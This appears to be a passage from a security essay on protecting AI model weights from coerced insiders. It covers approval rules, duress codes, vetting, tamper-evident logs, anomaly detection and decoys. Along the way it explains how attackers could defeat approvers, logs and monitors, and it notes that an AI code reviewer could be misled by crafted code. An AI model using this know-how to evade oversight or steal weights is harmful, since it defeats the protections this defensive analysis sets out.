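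Companies use large pools of approvers because people go on holiday and fall ill. If two named people must both approve and each is unavailable 10% of the time, the company can't act 19% of the time. Requiring any three of five people, as with a divided backup key, reduces this to about 0.9% and halves the attacker's chance of success compared with two named people. This takes more staff time, but it is the better choice for rare actions such as copying a whole model.

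These odds assume that failed attempts carry no risk for the attacker. Someone who threatens ten employees at a 5% success rate will probably fail with nine or ten of them, and any of those could tell the company. The figures for large pools are therefore too high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. But an attacker can research the pool and start with the person who seems easiest to coerce, whose chance of giving in may be much higher than 5%.

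Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one "custodian", a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, to take part in every operation on the weights. If three of the ten people are custodians, the attacker's chance of getting two people including a custodian is 4.8%, compared with 8.6% for any two. The improvement comes from the smaller group, since vetting does little against coercion. But anyone who learns who the custodians are also learns whom to threaten.

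### When an approver agrees too easily

A coerced engineer can deceive a colleague who is under no threat into approving an action, so the attacker may not have to coerce every approver. The table leaves out this possibility.

Suppose only one engineer can make requests and the attacker has a 5% chance of coercing her. If her approver accepts 90% of bad requests, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 5% × 0.9, or 4.5%, so the second signature removes only a tenth of the risk. To get close to the 0.25% in the table, the approver would have to catch nearly every bad request.

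A second person can even increase the risk. If two engineers can both make requests and each accepts 90% of the other's bad ones, the attacker usually needs only one of them. The chance of coercing both is 0.25%, and the chance of coercing exactly one is 9.5%, which gives:

0.25% + (9.5% × 0.9) ≈ 8.8%

This is worse than the 5% for one person acting alone, because the attacker can now try two people. The company should separate the roles so that people who request an action can't also approve the same kind of action for others.

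Approvers are inclined to agree because they trust their colleagues, don't want to delay them, and have almost never seen a malicious request. A junior engineer may also find it hard to refuse a director. Approvers should therefore work on a different team from the requester, and managers should treat refusals as a normal part of the job. Approvers also need time to check each request, which is another reason to keep the list of sensitive actions short.

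A refusal should stop the request until the security team has reviewed it. Otherwise, the requester can keep asking colleagues until one approves. If each colleague approves a bad request half the time, a requester who can ask three of them in turn will succeed 87.5% of the time.

AI can help with part of the review as an additional check, but it shouldn't replace one of the human approvers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and has no family to threaten, but an attacker may be able to mislead it with carefully written code or threaten the person who controls its settings.

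### The Northern Bank robbery

The figure for two named people also assumes that the two attempts are independent. If an attacker who can coerce the first person has a 50% chance of coercing the second, the combined chance is 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, ten times the figure in the table. The Northern Bank robbery in Belfast shows how attackers can link the two attempts.

The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported on paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, gives the official account. On December 19, 2004, armed men abducted two bank employees and their families. One employee lived at Poleglass, on the edge of Belfast, and the other at Loughinisland, about 20 miles away. The gang threatened to seriously harm the families, forced the two men to deliver about £26.5 million from the bank's headquarters the next day, and released everyone after the robbery. The commission concluded that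 the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied.

Members of the gang posed as police officers at the home of one of the men, Kevin McMullan, and said a relative had died in a car crash, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Belfast robbery began with lie, ended with freezing hike*. They took his wife away at gunpoint and told him that both families would die if either he or his colleague, Chris Ward, refused to help or raised the alarm, so each man had to think about the other's family as well as his own.

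In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, Ward said the gang claimed to know everything about him and his family, then took him to McMullan's house, where it gave both men detailed instructions. A court later acquitted Ward, a bank employee, of taking part willingly.

There is good but unofficial evidence that the bank relied on shared control. The day after the robbery, John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, told the Associated Press that the vault had two sets of combinations, so that no one person knew both. He thought this was probably why the gang chose two officials. Bunn and Sagan also describe a two-person vault, but the commission's report doesn't mention the locks.

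Shared control did make the robbery harder. O'Connor estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four guarding each family. On that estimate, coercing three people would take at least 12 guards, more than the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 category, though a state could still manage it. Shared control failed in the robbery because the gang could find out which two people it needed and reach both on the same night.

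The bank had chances to notice the theft. Ward carried more than £1 million out of the building in a sports bag as a trial run before the gang emptied the vault, according to Press Gazette. The police didn't learn of the robbery until three hours after the robbers had left. The two men controlled access to the vault, but apparently nobody else had to approve the money leaving the building. An AI company can avoid this weakness by requiring a different group of people to approve large transfers out of its network, so that those who can access the weights can't also send them out.

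The robbery shows that if one attacker can threaten both approvers, a company can't treat their chances of being compromised as independent and multiply them. It is only one case, so it doesn't show how often shared control fails, and banknotes are easier to use than a stolen model.

### Making approvers harder to reach

Approvers should live and work far enough apart that one group can't easily threaten them all. The 20 miles between the two homes in Northern Ireland didn't stop the gang. Offices in different cities or countries would be better, because the attacker would have to run several operations at once. Distance helps more against criminals than against a state with agents in many places.

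Choosing approvers at random helps because the attacker can't know in advance whom to threaten. Suppose ten people can make and approve requests, the attacker has an independent 5% chance of coercing each of them, and approvers who haven't been coerced reject every bad request. If a coerced engineer can choose her approver, the attacker needs to coerce any two of the ten and succeeds 8.6% of the time. If the system picks the approver at random from the other nine and allows only one try, the chance falls to about 1.1%. This is because the attacker coerces 0.5 people on average and has a 40% chance of coercing at least one, who makes the request. That leaves an average of 0.1 coerced colleagues who could approve it, each with a 1 in 9 chance of being picked.

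The company can also hide the approver's identity from the requester until the decision is made. Colleagues may still guess it from the staff rota, and the approver may have to reveal it by calling to ask questions. A member of the security team could make the call instead. The protected log should still record the approver's name, so that the approver can be held responsible for a bad decision.

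NIST suggests rotating the people who share authorization, to make it harder for them to conspire. Rotation also makes an attacker's research on the approvers go out of date. But the company should remove people's power to approve when their turn ends. Otherwise the pool of approvers grows with every rotation, and an attacker is more likely to find enough of them to coerce or recruit.

### A mandatory delay

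Coercion is easier to keep up for an hour than for several days. RAND says that at SL3, sensitive actions should wait for a review by security staff, which may cause a significant delay. At SL4, it adds a minimum wait, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change to the code that controls access to weights and deploying it. During that time, several people can see the change and block it if it looks malicious.

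The main purpose of RAND's delay was to stop an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The delay works against coercion in a similar way, by bringing in people the attacker doesn't control. If five colleagues look at a change and each has an independent 30% chance of spotting a problem with it, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If each assumes the others have checked, the chance could be close to zero, so the company should assign the review to named people.

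A delay also gives a threatened employee more time to use a covert alarm. However, the Northern Bank gang took the families on Sunday night and held them for most of a day before it started emptying the vault at about 6 p.m. on Monday. A 24-hour wait would have made the robbery longer and riskier but might not have prevented it. Companies usually plan well in advance to copy a whole model to a new site, so a wait of several days for that action would be safer and cause little disruption.

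A waiting period can conflict with keeping approvers' identities secret. If the system names the approver at the start of a 24-hour wait, an attacker has 24 hours to find that person's family. The system should instead choose the final approver at the end of the wait and request a decision soon afterwards.

Delay does the most harm in an emergency. Suppose engineers discover that a flaw in the access code is letting someone read the weights. Over a fast connection, the thief could finish copying them long before a 24-hour wait for the repair ended. NIST advises organisations to consider this kind of risk when an immediate response is needed to protect public safety or the environment.

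A company can avoid most of this problem by applying the delay only to actions that increase access. Anyone on duty should be able to disconnect a server or cancel a permission immediately, without approval, but restoring access should require approval from several people. An attacker could still force an employee to shut down a service, which might cost the company a lot of money, but the weights would stay where they are. Engineers could also return immediately to the previous approved version of the code, provided it doesn't have the same flaw.

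Sometimes an emergency can only be fixed with new code that can't wait a day. The company can allow this if more people than usual approve the code, including a senior executive and a member of the security team who has spoken to the requester in private. If emergencies required fewer approvals, an attacker would benefit from faking one.

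## Supporting staff and letting them signal duress

A waiting period protects the weights, but it also leaves a threatened engineer with her attacker for longer. A company that relies on delay should make its staff harder to threaten and give anyone under threat a safe way to ask for help.

### Making staff harder to find and threaten

An attacker first has to find out who can reach the weights. Staff often reveal this through job titles, conference biographies and posts about their work. A company can give people with privileged access ordinary public titles, keep the access list out of its internal directory, and ask staff not to discuss their permissions outside work. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. This hides only their employer, which an attacker can find on a networking site, so hiding their exact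 role matters more. Former colleagues will still know some of the people with access.

Travel is a particular risk because the employee is away from colleagues and may be in a country whose government wants the model. For someone who can reach the weights, a careful trip would go like this:

1. She tells the security team where she is going and when.
2. The company suspends her privileged access and removes her from the list of approvers before she leaves.
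3. She leaves her usual laptop and security key in the office. She takes a clean laptop that holds only what the trip requires.
4. She and the security team agree on check-in times and a code word.
5. When she returns, someone from the security team speaks to her alone. The company wipes the laptop and restores her access in person.

Anyone who forces her to unlock the laptop will get very little. She must not be able to restore her own access from abroad, or an attacker could make her do so. A government could also let her go home and threaten her relatives later, which is why the private conversation in step 5 matters.

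Even without the personal protection that RAND reserves for SL5, a company can pay for home alarms, get employees' home addresses removed from commercial databases, and give families a number to call at any hour. If someone receives a threat, the company can pay for a hotel that night. It can do much less for relatives abroad, because no company can protect them from the government of the country where they live. It can still pay for a lawyer, ask its own government for help, and let the employee give up access for a while without losing pay. The company should be honest with employees about these limits.

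### Telling attackers that one person is not enough

An attacker who thinks any senior engineer can copy the weights alone has a reason to kidnap one. If he knows the engineer also needs a colleague's approval and has to wait several days, he may decide the crime isn't worth the risk. A company should therefore publish the rule but keep the approvers' names secret. Anthropic has already described its two-person control publicly.

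An attacker may not believe an engineer who says she can't do what he wants, since a frightened person has every reason to say so and her employer has a reason to exaggerate its security. He might hurt her to find out. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on her word, such as a published assessment by an outside auditor or a standard screen that shows every requester which approvals are missing. Staff should know that they are free to explain the approval rule to an attacker.

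An attacker who believes the rule might threaten two people, as the Northern Bank gang did, or demand something one person can give him, such as a research idea. Publishing the rule is still sensible, because attackers would otherwise discover it only after they have taken someone.

### Second PINs, code words and missed check-ins

A duress signal lets a threatened person raise an alarm while appearing to comply. For example, an engineer could enter a second PIN that logs her in as usual but alerts the security team. If an approver calls her about an unusual request, she could use a code phrase, such as a question about a colleague who doesn't exist.

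A missed check-in raises the alarm when an employee can't reach a phone or keyboard. An attacker can force her to check in, so the message also needs a code word that signals duress. Forgotten check-ins cause false alarms. If 50 employees check in daily and each forgets once every 200 days, the security team will get a false alarm every four days on average. Check-ins therefore work better for trips and other risky periods than as a daily routine.

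### When the attacker knows the scheme

Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), examined what happens when the attacker knows that a second password exists. They assumed he can watch the victim type, make her log in again with a different password, or make her write down all her passwords and choose one at random. The usual scheme of one regular password and one panic password then works only against certain attackers.

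Suppose a burglar forces an employee to switch off an office alarm. She has a real code and a panic code, which also switches off the alarm but calls the police. The burglar must avoid that call, so making her enter both codes would fail. He does better by making her write down both and choosing one himself, which gives him a 50% chance of avoiding the call. If she had four panic codes and one real one, his chance would be 20%.

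The scheme fails if the attacker needs only one genuine login and can escape before help arrives. Clark and Hengartner give the example of a cash machine that issues marked notes when someone enters a panic PIN. A robber makes the victim withdraw money twice, using a different PIN each time. One of the PINs must be real, so the robber leaves with some unmarked notes.

Someone stealing weights could be in either position, depending on the company's other defences. If the thief can copy a model in a minute with one login, he can ignore the alarm and demand both codes. If the copy needs a colleague's approval and then takes days to leave the network, an alarm at any point can stop him, and demanding repeated logins works against him. Duress codes are therefore most useful to a company that already has egress limits and multi-party authorization.

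Clark and Hengartner proposed 2P-lock as a remedy for the cash-machine problem. It locks the account whenever someone enters two different valid passwords within a set period, in either order, so the lock doesn't reveal which was real. It works against a robber who has to leave soon, but not against someone who can wait until the account unlocks. An attacker who knows that the victim logged in normally an hour ago can also tell that any password that locks the account is a panic password.

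Clark and Hengartner suggested using a password of five dictionary words against patient attackers. One combination is the real password, and any other counts as a panic password, so the victim never runs out of them. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows 25,000⁵, or about 2⁷³, combinations. They expected the system to catch many typing mistakes, because a misspelt word usually isn't in the dictionary.

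These schemes weren't tested on users, and mistakes could be a serious problem. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) studied a similar idea in online voting, where people can give a coercer a fake credential whose votes the system silently discards. Of 120 participants who received fake credentials in a mock election, 96% understood them, but 10% voted with a fake one by mistake.

Employees who log in every day should do much better, but even rare mistakes add up. If 200 people log in five times a day for 250 days a year and enter the panic PIN by mistake once in 10,000 logins, the security team will get 25 false alarms a year. After a few years without a real alarm, responders may assume that every alarm is a mistake. The panic PIN should therefore look nothing like a typing error. Clark and Hengartner's example, which swaps the last two digits of the normal PIN, is easy to remember but also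 easy to type by accident.

The employee and the company have to agree on the code beforehand. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) makes this argument for online voting. At a company, the natural time to do this is when staff receive their security keys in person. Clark and Hengartner warn that a reset process gives the attacker another way in, so staff should change the code only in person and in private.

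If a system accepts panic passwords, a victim can't prove that she has entered the real one. This is useful in elections, because people who sell their votes can't prove how they voted. But it can endanger a hostage, because an attacker who suspects a panic code may keep hurting her after she has entered the real password. The company should let her decide whether to use the code, and never punish her for deciding that it was too dangerous.

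### Choosing a response that doesn't endanger the victim

A company has to decide in advance how its systems will respond to a duress signal. The table compares the options by what the attacker will notice.

| Response | What the attacker sees | Risk to the victim | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alarm | A normal login | Low until the attacker notices help arriving | None by itself |
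| Decoy | Fake or outdated weights | Low at first, high once he tests them | Wastes his time |
| Delay | A waiting period | Lower if everyone always faces the same wait, though it may prolong her captivity | Gives responders time |
| Refusal | A failed login | High, because he may blame her | Blocks this attempt |
| Destroying the decryption key | Files that no longer open | Very high | Makes that copy useless |

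The best choice is a silent alarm combined with a delay on every sensitive request, which must be the same whether the employee enters her normal code or the panic code. If only the panic code caused a delay, an attacker could threaten to hurt her for any delay.

Decoys work better for votes than for weights. A coercer can't see whether the system counted a vote, but he can run a stolen model to test how good it is. He can also make the victim log in with different passwords and compare what each one opens. If the system generates new fake data each time, whatever appears twice is probably real. RAND suggests leaving fake weights on a server as a trap for intruders, but notes that many experts think such traps are ineffective. Using fake weights to deceive a coercer is riskier, because he can punish the victim if he discovers the deception.

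*pam_panic*, by Bandie, is a Linux login module that erases the keys to an encrypted disk when the user enters a panic password or uses a panic device. This may suit someone who fears that the police will seize their laptop, but it suits an AI company poorly. Other copies of the model would remain, and the engineer would still be next to an attacker who had just watched the files become unreadable.

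### Security keys have no duress PIN

FIDO2 doesn't support a duress PIN. The standard gives each security key a single PIN, which the key checks itself. The signed response shows the server that the key checked a PIN or fingerprint, but not which finger the owner used. Entering a wrong PIN on purpose doesn't help, because the key won't sign. A manufacturer could add a second PIN to its own devices, but browsers and servers would also need a non-standard extension to pass on the alarm.

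A company can put the signal on its own server instead. After checking the security key, the login page could ask for a short code and accept either a normal one or a duress one. Phishing protection would stay the same, since a stolen code is useless without the key. *ARMOR* (2026), a design for protecting stored passwords, suggests a similar feature as an extension, in which a duress password logs the user in normally and raises a silent alarm. The paper doesn't evaluate it.

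### Logins designed to resist coercion

Some researchers have tried to build logins that resist coercion without a signal from the victim. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov and colleagues (2012) used a hidden key sequence that people can't recite, to stop an attacker from extracting the secret and then logging in alone.

There are about 248 billion possible sequences. Bojinov and colleagues imagined an attacker who captures 100 trained users and tests 100,000 guesses on each, which would take about a year of non-stop play per person. They put the chance of finding a valid sequence at about 1 in 65,000, although their numbers give about 1 in 25,000. They also had 34 people play every possible three-key fragment, to see whether better scores would reveal the fragments they had learned. The players got 73.9% of the learned fragments right and 73.2% of the others, a difference too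 small to be useful, though longer fragments might reveal more.

The method was unreliable for legitimate users too. After one week, the test could detect the learned sequence in 15 of 32 people. After two weeks, a test twice as long could detect it in 49 of 80. Each login took five to six minutes and needed a guard to check that the right person was playing without electronic help. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledged that if the system allowed remote logins, an attacker could force a user to log in and then take over the session. Engineers usually connect to model servers remotely, so the method would not suit them. Schneier (2012), in *Implicit Passwords*, liked the direction of the research but thought people would not spend 45 minutes learning a password and then a few more minutes on every login.

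*Chill-Pass*, which identifies people by their reactions to music they have chosen, addresses the forced login instead. In the experiment by Wolotsky and colleagues, the system accepted all five genuine attempts and wrongly accepted 7 of 80 attempts by other people. Five attempts are too few to show that it reliably accepts genuine users, since a system that rejected 45% of them would have about a 5% chance of accepting all five attempts. Chill-Pass also accepted 10 of 15 attempts in which the right person listened to the wrong music, so it may have recognised general features of each person more than their response to the chosen music.

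Wolotsky and colleagues didn't test the system under coercion, because threatening or severely stressing their subjects would have been unethical. As a result, nobody knows how often it would detect a forced login. Even if it worked perfectly, it would refuse the login, which is one of the most dangerous responses for the victim. Each login would also require special equipment and a minute of music. These problems, and the difficulty of telling coercion from ordinary stress, help explain why companies don't use it.

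Later work has not solved the testing problem. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes systems that identify people by vital signs such as heartbeat, and says that the stress of a forced login would probably trigger an alarm. One radar system in the survey identified people with 95% accuracy in a test with 54 participants, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects coercion. Work on detection continues, and *LABBA* (2026), a paper on behavioural login, cites a system by Almehmadi that uses several biometrics and a language model to detect coercion. For now, a company is better off with a duress code, which is cheap and doesn't depend on predicting how a frightened person's body will react.

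### Making it safe to report early

An employee who has done an attacker a small favour will report it early only if she expects the company to help her. At SL2, RAND wants reporting a lost device to be very easy and blameless. Companies should make it just as easy and blameless to report suspicious contacts and small breaches.

For SL3, however, RAND suggests telling employees that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even if it results from negligence. An engineer who has copied one harmless-looking file for a new friend could take this as a reason to say nothing, which leaves her in the attacker's power. A company can instead promise not to fire or sue anyone who promptly reports a breach, and threaten prosecution only for people who hide one, though it can't promise that a public prosecutor won't bring charges. A willing insider might abuse this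 policy by inventing a threat, so reporting should not automatically restore someone's access.

The reporting line should be open at all hours and reachable from a personal phone, since an attacker may control the employee's laptop. Contractors and families should be able to use it too. NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023), British government guidance for data-centre operators, recommends confidential ways to report concerns about anyone with access. It also warns that contractors may get little welfare support from the firms that employ them. A contract technician who can open a server cabinet may therefore be easier to coerce than an engineer supported by a large employer.

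Colleagues can also notice that something is wrong. RAND, citing a US Department of Defense report, says that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed concerning behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only convicted employees, and some witnesses may have seen the signs as suspicious only in hindsight. Even if hindsight raised the figure, nobody had noticed anything in more than 60% of the cases.

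Most people who seem troubled are not under threat. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees is being coerced, and colleagues have a 40% chance of noticing that something is wrong. Suppose also that 2% of the other employees seem just as worried for ordinary reasons. On average, colleagues will notice 0.4 victims of coercion and about 20 people with ordinary problems, so only about 1 in 50 of the people they notice will be a victim. When someone reports a worried colleague, the company should therefore first offer help privately and investigate only if there is more evidence.

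According to press reports, AI companies' training concentrates mainly on spotting spies. Mint reports that OpenAI tells staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. The company also tells them how spies sent a US diplomat in Russia a blonde woman with champagne, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. Stories like this help people recognise an approach. Staff also need to practise how to respond, including whom to call and what to say if someone is listening, and to know what the company will do for their family.

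### Vetting and the five personnel tiers

Vetting can reveal who may need support, but it can't show how someone will react if a relative is in danger. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL) based on its access to important models and critical systems.

| Tier | Main requirements it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks |
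| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems, special rules for those who guard the weights, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone would complete a detailed background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter and calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights. Even six months is too long to catch most threats in time, since an attacker could coerce someone the week after a screening.

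Thiergart and colleagues accept that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can and may need government help. The duties to report travel and foreign contacts are more promising against coercion, because they give an employee a routine occasion to say that someone has approached her. But the draft would also let the company suspend access when warning signs appear. If staff see suspension as a punishment, they will avoid mentioning anything that could lead to it.

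The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons. After the initial screening, supervisors and medical staff keep assessing whether each person is fit for the work, and people have to report their own problems. Commanders can suspend someone from nuclear duties temporarily and let them return when the problem is over. An AI company could copy this by treating a suspension as a safety measure that doesn't affect pay or promotion. Some people will hide problems anyway, especially if they enjoy the work or its status.

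In British practice, "aftercare" means both checking on staff and supporting them. *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a government guide for companies whose staff hold security clearances, says that aftercare includes continuing assessment, disciplinary and welfare procedures, and efforts to build a good security culture, as well as annual forms. This is a better way to deal with coercion than screening alone, because the person who asks about an employee's circumstances can also offer help.

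### Whether to screen people by nationality

According to Mint, several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis, because a foreign government can coerce even loyal employees through their relatives at home.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) says officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but the industry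 objected.

Just Security opposes a general ban because it would drive researchers to competitors, especially in China. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It recommends matching checks to the harm each person's access could cause. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move raw weights would face the most rigorous ones.

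This approach draws on US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't rule out access. The test is whether someone has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with their citizens. This is fairer than judging people by their passports and more relevant to coercion, since a naturalised American may have parents in China while a Chinese citizen may have no close relatives there. But an engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with a Chinese citizen, and she would have a reason to hide the calls if she could lose her job for reporting them. The company should use what she reports to offer her protection, and should limit what she could be forced to do in the same way it does for all staff.

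Privacy law complicates these checks. In California, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a job candidate has to disclose it, get written consent and provide a copy on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Candidates couldn't correct mistakes in a report they never see, so the government would need to give them a way to appeal.

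### Strict rules and the dismissals at OpenAI

Strict rules about sensitive information can discourage people from raising legitimate concerns. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

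The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

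The public accounts don't establish who is right. A company needs to control what staff tell outsiders, since a spy could pose as an evaluator, and a rule that exempts anyone with good intentions would be easy to exploit. But employees who believe that colleagues lost their jobs for talking to an approved evaluator may decide it is safest to tell nobody anything. Someone under threat might decide the same, although there is no evidence that the dismissals have had this effect.

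A company can reduce the conflict by stating in writing which outsiders staff may talk to and what they may share. It should also keep the line for reporting threats separate from the team that investigates leaks, because an engineer who has already given an attacker one document is unlikely to call that team.

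## Monitoring privileged access, responding and testing

A threatened engineer may think it too dangerous to ask for help. The company then has to spot the theft from its own records and stop it without putting her in more danger. It is fairly easy to record what people do on a model server, but much harder to recognise coercion in those records, because coercion is rare and can look exactly like ordinary work.

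### What to record about each session

At SL1, RAND asks only for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. This can help investigators after a theft, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an access made sense at the time. A company should record much more about any session that can reach the weights or change their protection.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Person and account | Someone working on a system outside their job |
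| Device | A laptop this person has never used before |
| Security key, by serial number | A login with a spare key |
| Purpose | A repair that nobody planned |
| Approver, and the time taken to decide | Approvals given within seconds |
| Commands | Steps that have nothing to do with the stated purpose |
| Data out, and its destination | More data than the task needs |

The stated purpose of a session is the most useful log entry against coercion. An attacker can force an engineer to use her own laptop and security key, so those entries will look normal, but he also needs a believable reason for the session. A reviewer can compare that reason with the repair schedule and the commands she ran.

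The company should record commands and outgoing data outside the server, because an engineer with full control of a server can switch off a recorder running on it. Commands can pass through a gateway that records them, and network equipment can measure how much data leaves the server. The gateway should leave out PINs and session tokens so that its log doesn't become a store of credentials. Duress alarms belong in a separate log that only a few responders can read, because an attacker might make the engineer open the ordinary one.

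### Keeping administrators from changing the log

A coerced administrator who can edit the log can hide what she did. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore calls for storage that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. If software alone enforces this, someone who controls the storage system may still find a way around it.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. The system computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

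hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

In a hash-chained log, changing one record changes its hash and every later one. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest hash every few minutes to a different team, which keeps its own copies. If the administrator rewrites the log, the first hash that differs from the team's copy shows roughly where the changes begin.

The people who run the model servers should not administer the log, and those who do should not have access to the weights. To steal a model and erase the evidence, an attacker then has to coerce someone in each group. Deleting records early should require approval from both groups.

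At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that prevents changes to the model servers' records. The servers send these records through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to a separate network with no other outside connection. An attacker who controls a model server can't use the diode to edit records the server has already sent.

The server also gets no confirmation that a record arrived, so it should number its records and send each one more than once. A gap in the numbers, or a sudden stop in the records, should raise an alert. The diode protects only records that have passed through it, and an attacker could still switch off the source or feed in false records.

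### Fixed rules and anomaly detection

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a particular thing happens, such as a model server connecting to an unknown address. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe the system Google has used since 2018 to detect malicious insiders. They say well-tuned rules are excellent at catching the behaviour they target, but that attackers and company systems change too fast for anyone to write a rule for every attack.

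Detection rules can also weaken over time as staff add exceptions to stop repeated false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections. An exception for a nightly backup job also hides a thief who uses that job, so every exception needs an owner and an end date.

Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each person or program and flags departures from it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes this as the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials, as a coerced insider's attack does. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes monitoring model servers for signs such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections and a large increase in the number of connections.

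Google's system, Facade, looks for a mismatch between a person and what they open:

1. A neural network turns facts about the employee, such as their role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers.
2. Another network does the same for a document, database table or internal web service, using the people who have accessed it before.
3. During training, the two lists move closer together for real accesses and further apart for artificial mismatches. Google therefore needs no examples of past attacks.
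4. In use, the distance between the lists is the anomaly score.
5. The system discards odd accesses that several similar colleagues made at about the same time, because they probably share a project. It then combines each person's remaining activity over a week into one score.

Step 5 greatly reduces false alarms for some kinds of access, but assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that multi-party authorization relies on the same assumption. An attacker who can coerce several members of one team might therefore defeat both defences.

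Fifteen Google employees volunteered to test Facade by acting as malicious insiders. They used their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, but took no data out of the company. Some looked for AI research, including model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would investigate the ten most suspicious people each day and recognise any attacker among them. Under those assumptions, Facade found three or four of the 15.

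That is a good result for ten investigations a day in a company with more than 100,000 employees. But Facade missed about three-quarters of the attackers, even though the calculation assumed that analysts made no mistakes. The volunteers were also looking outside their usual work, which is the behavior Facade should detect. Facade cannot yet assess service accounts or AI agents, because its assessments of people depend partly on their colleagues.

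### Decoy files

A decoy is a file or system that nobody needs for their work, so any use of it is suspicious. RAND suggests putting fake weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use, and setting an alert for anyone opening them. RAND includes decoys in SL3 despite the doubts of many experts.

Those experts have a strong argument in cases of coercion. An engineer who works with the weights knows where the real ones are, so an attacker who coerces her doesn't need to search for them. A decoy is more likely to catch someone who has taken over her account and is exploring without her help.

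The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys with 121 organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the centre warned that badly configured decoys may miss threats, create a false sense of security or help attackers get in. The centre also found evidence that attackers become less confident when they know an organisation uses decoys, although 90% of organisations prefer not to say publicly that they do. An AI company could announce that it uses decoys while keeping their locations secret.

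An employee may open a decoy by accident, so opening one doesn't prove bad intent. Suppose each of 100 people does this once every 100 years on average. If the company acts the first time someone opens a decoy, it gets about one false alarm a year. If it waits until the same person opens a decoy twice within a year, it gets about one false alarm every 200 years, provided the accidents are independent. But it then misses a thief who opens only one decoy.

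*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice between acting the first time someone touches a decoy and waiting for more evidence. Waiting can reduce the total harm from thefts and false accusations. But if a company adds decoys or monitors for longer to catch as many thieves as before, it may lose the reduction in false alarms. Acting on the first touch can be best when an undetected thief does far more harm than a false accusation, as is probably the case for model weights. The company can also make a false alarm much less harmful by pausing the session and calling the person without accusing them.

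### Why almost every alert is false

Suppose 100 people each open 20 sessions a day on 250 days a year, making 500,000 sessions. If the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions, analysts get 500 false alerts a year. Suppose also that an attacker coerces someone into one session every ten years, and the detector has an 80% chance of catching it. That gives an average of 0.08 real alerts a year, so the share of alerts that are real is:

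0.08 ÷ (500 + 0.08) ≈ 1 in 6,250

Nobody knows how often coercion happens, but even if it were ten times as common, only about 1 alert in 630 would be real.

Two alerts each working day is a manageable workload, but over ten years an analyst could clear 5,000 innocent sessions and see at most one real case. By then, the analyst will expect every alert to be false. An alert this weak can justify a phone call or a pause in a transfer, but not an accusation.

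Larger systems also have a workload problem. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company with 10 million events a day. The same 0.1% rate would produce 10,000 alerts daily there, and analysts would soon ignore them.

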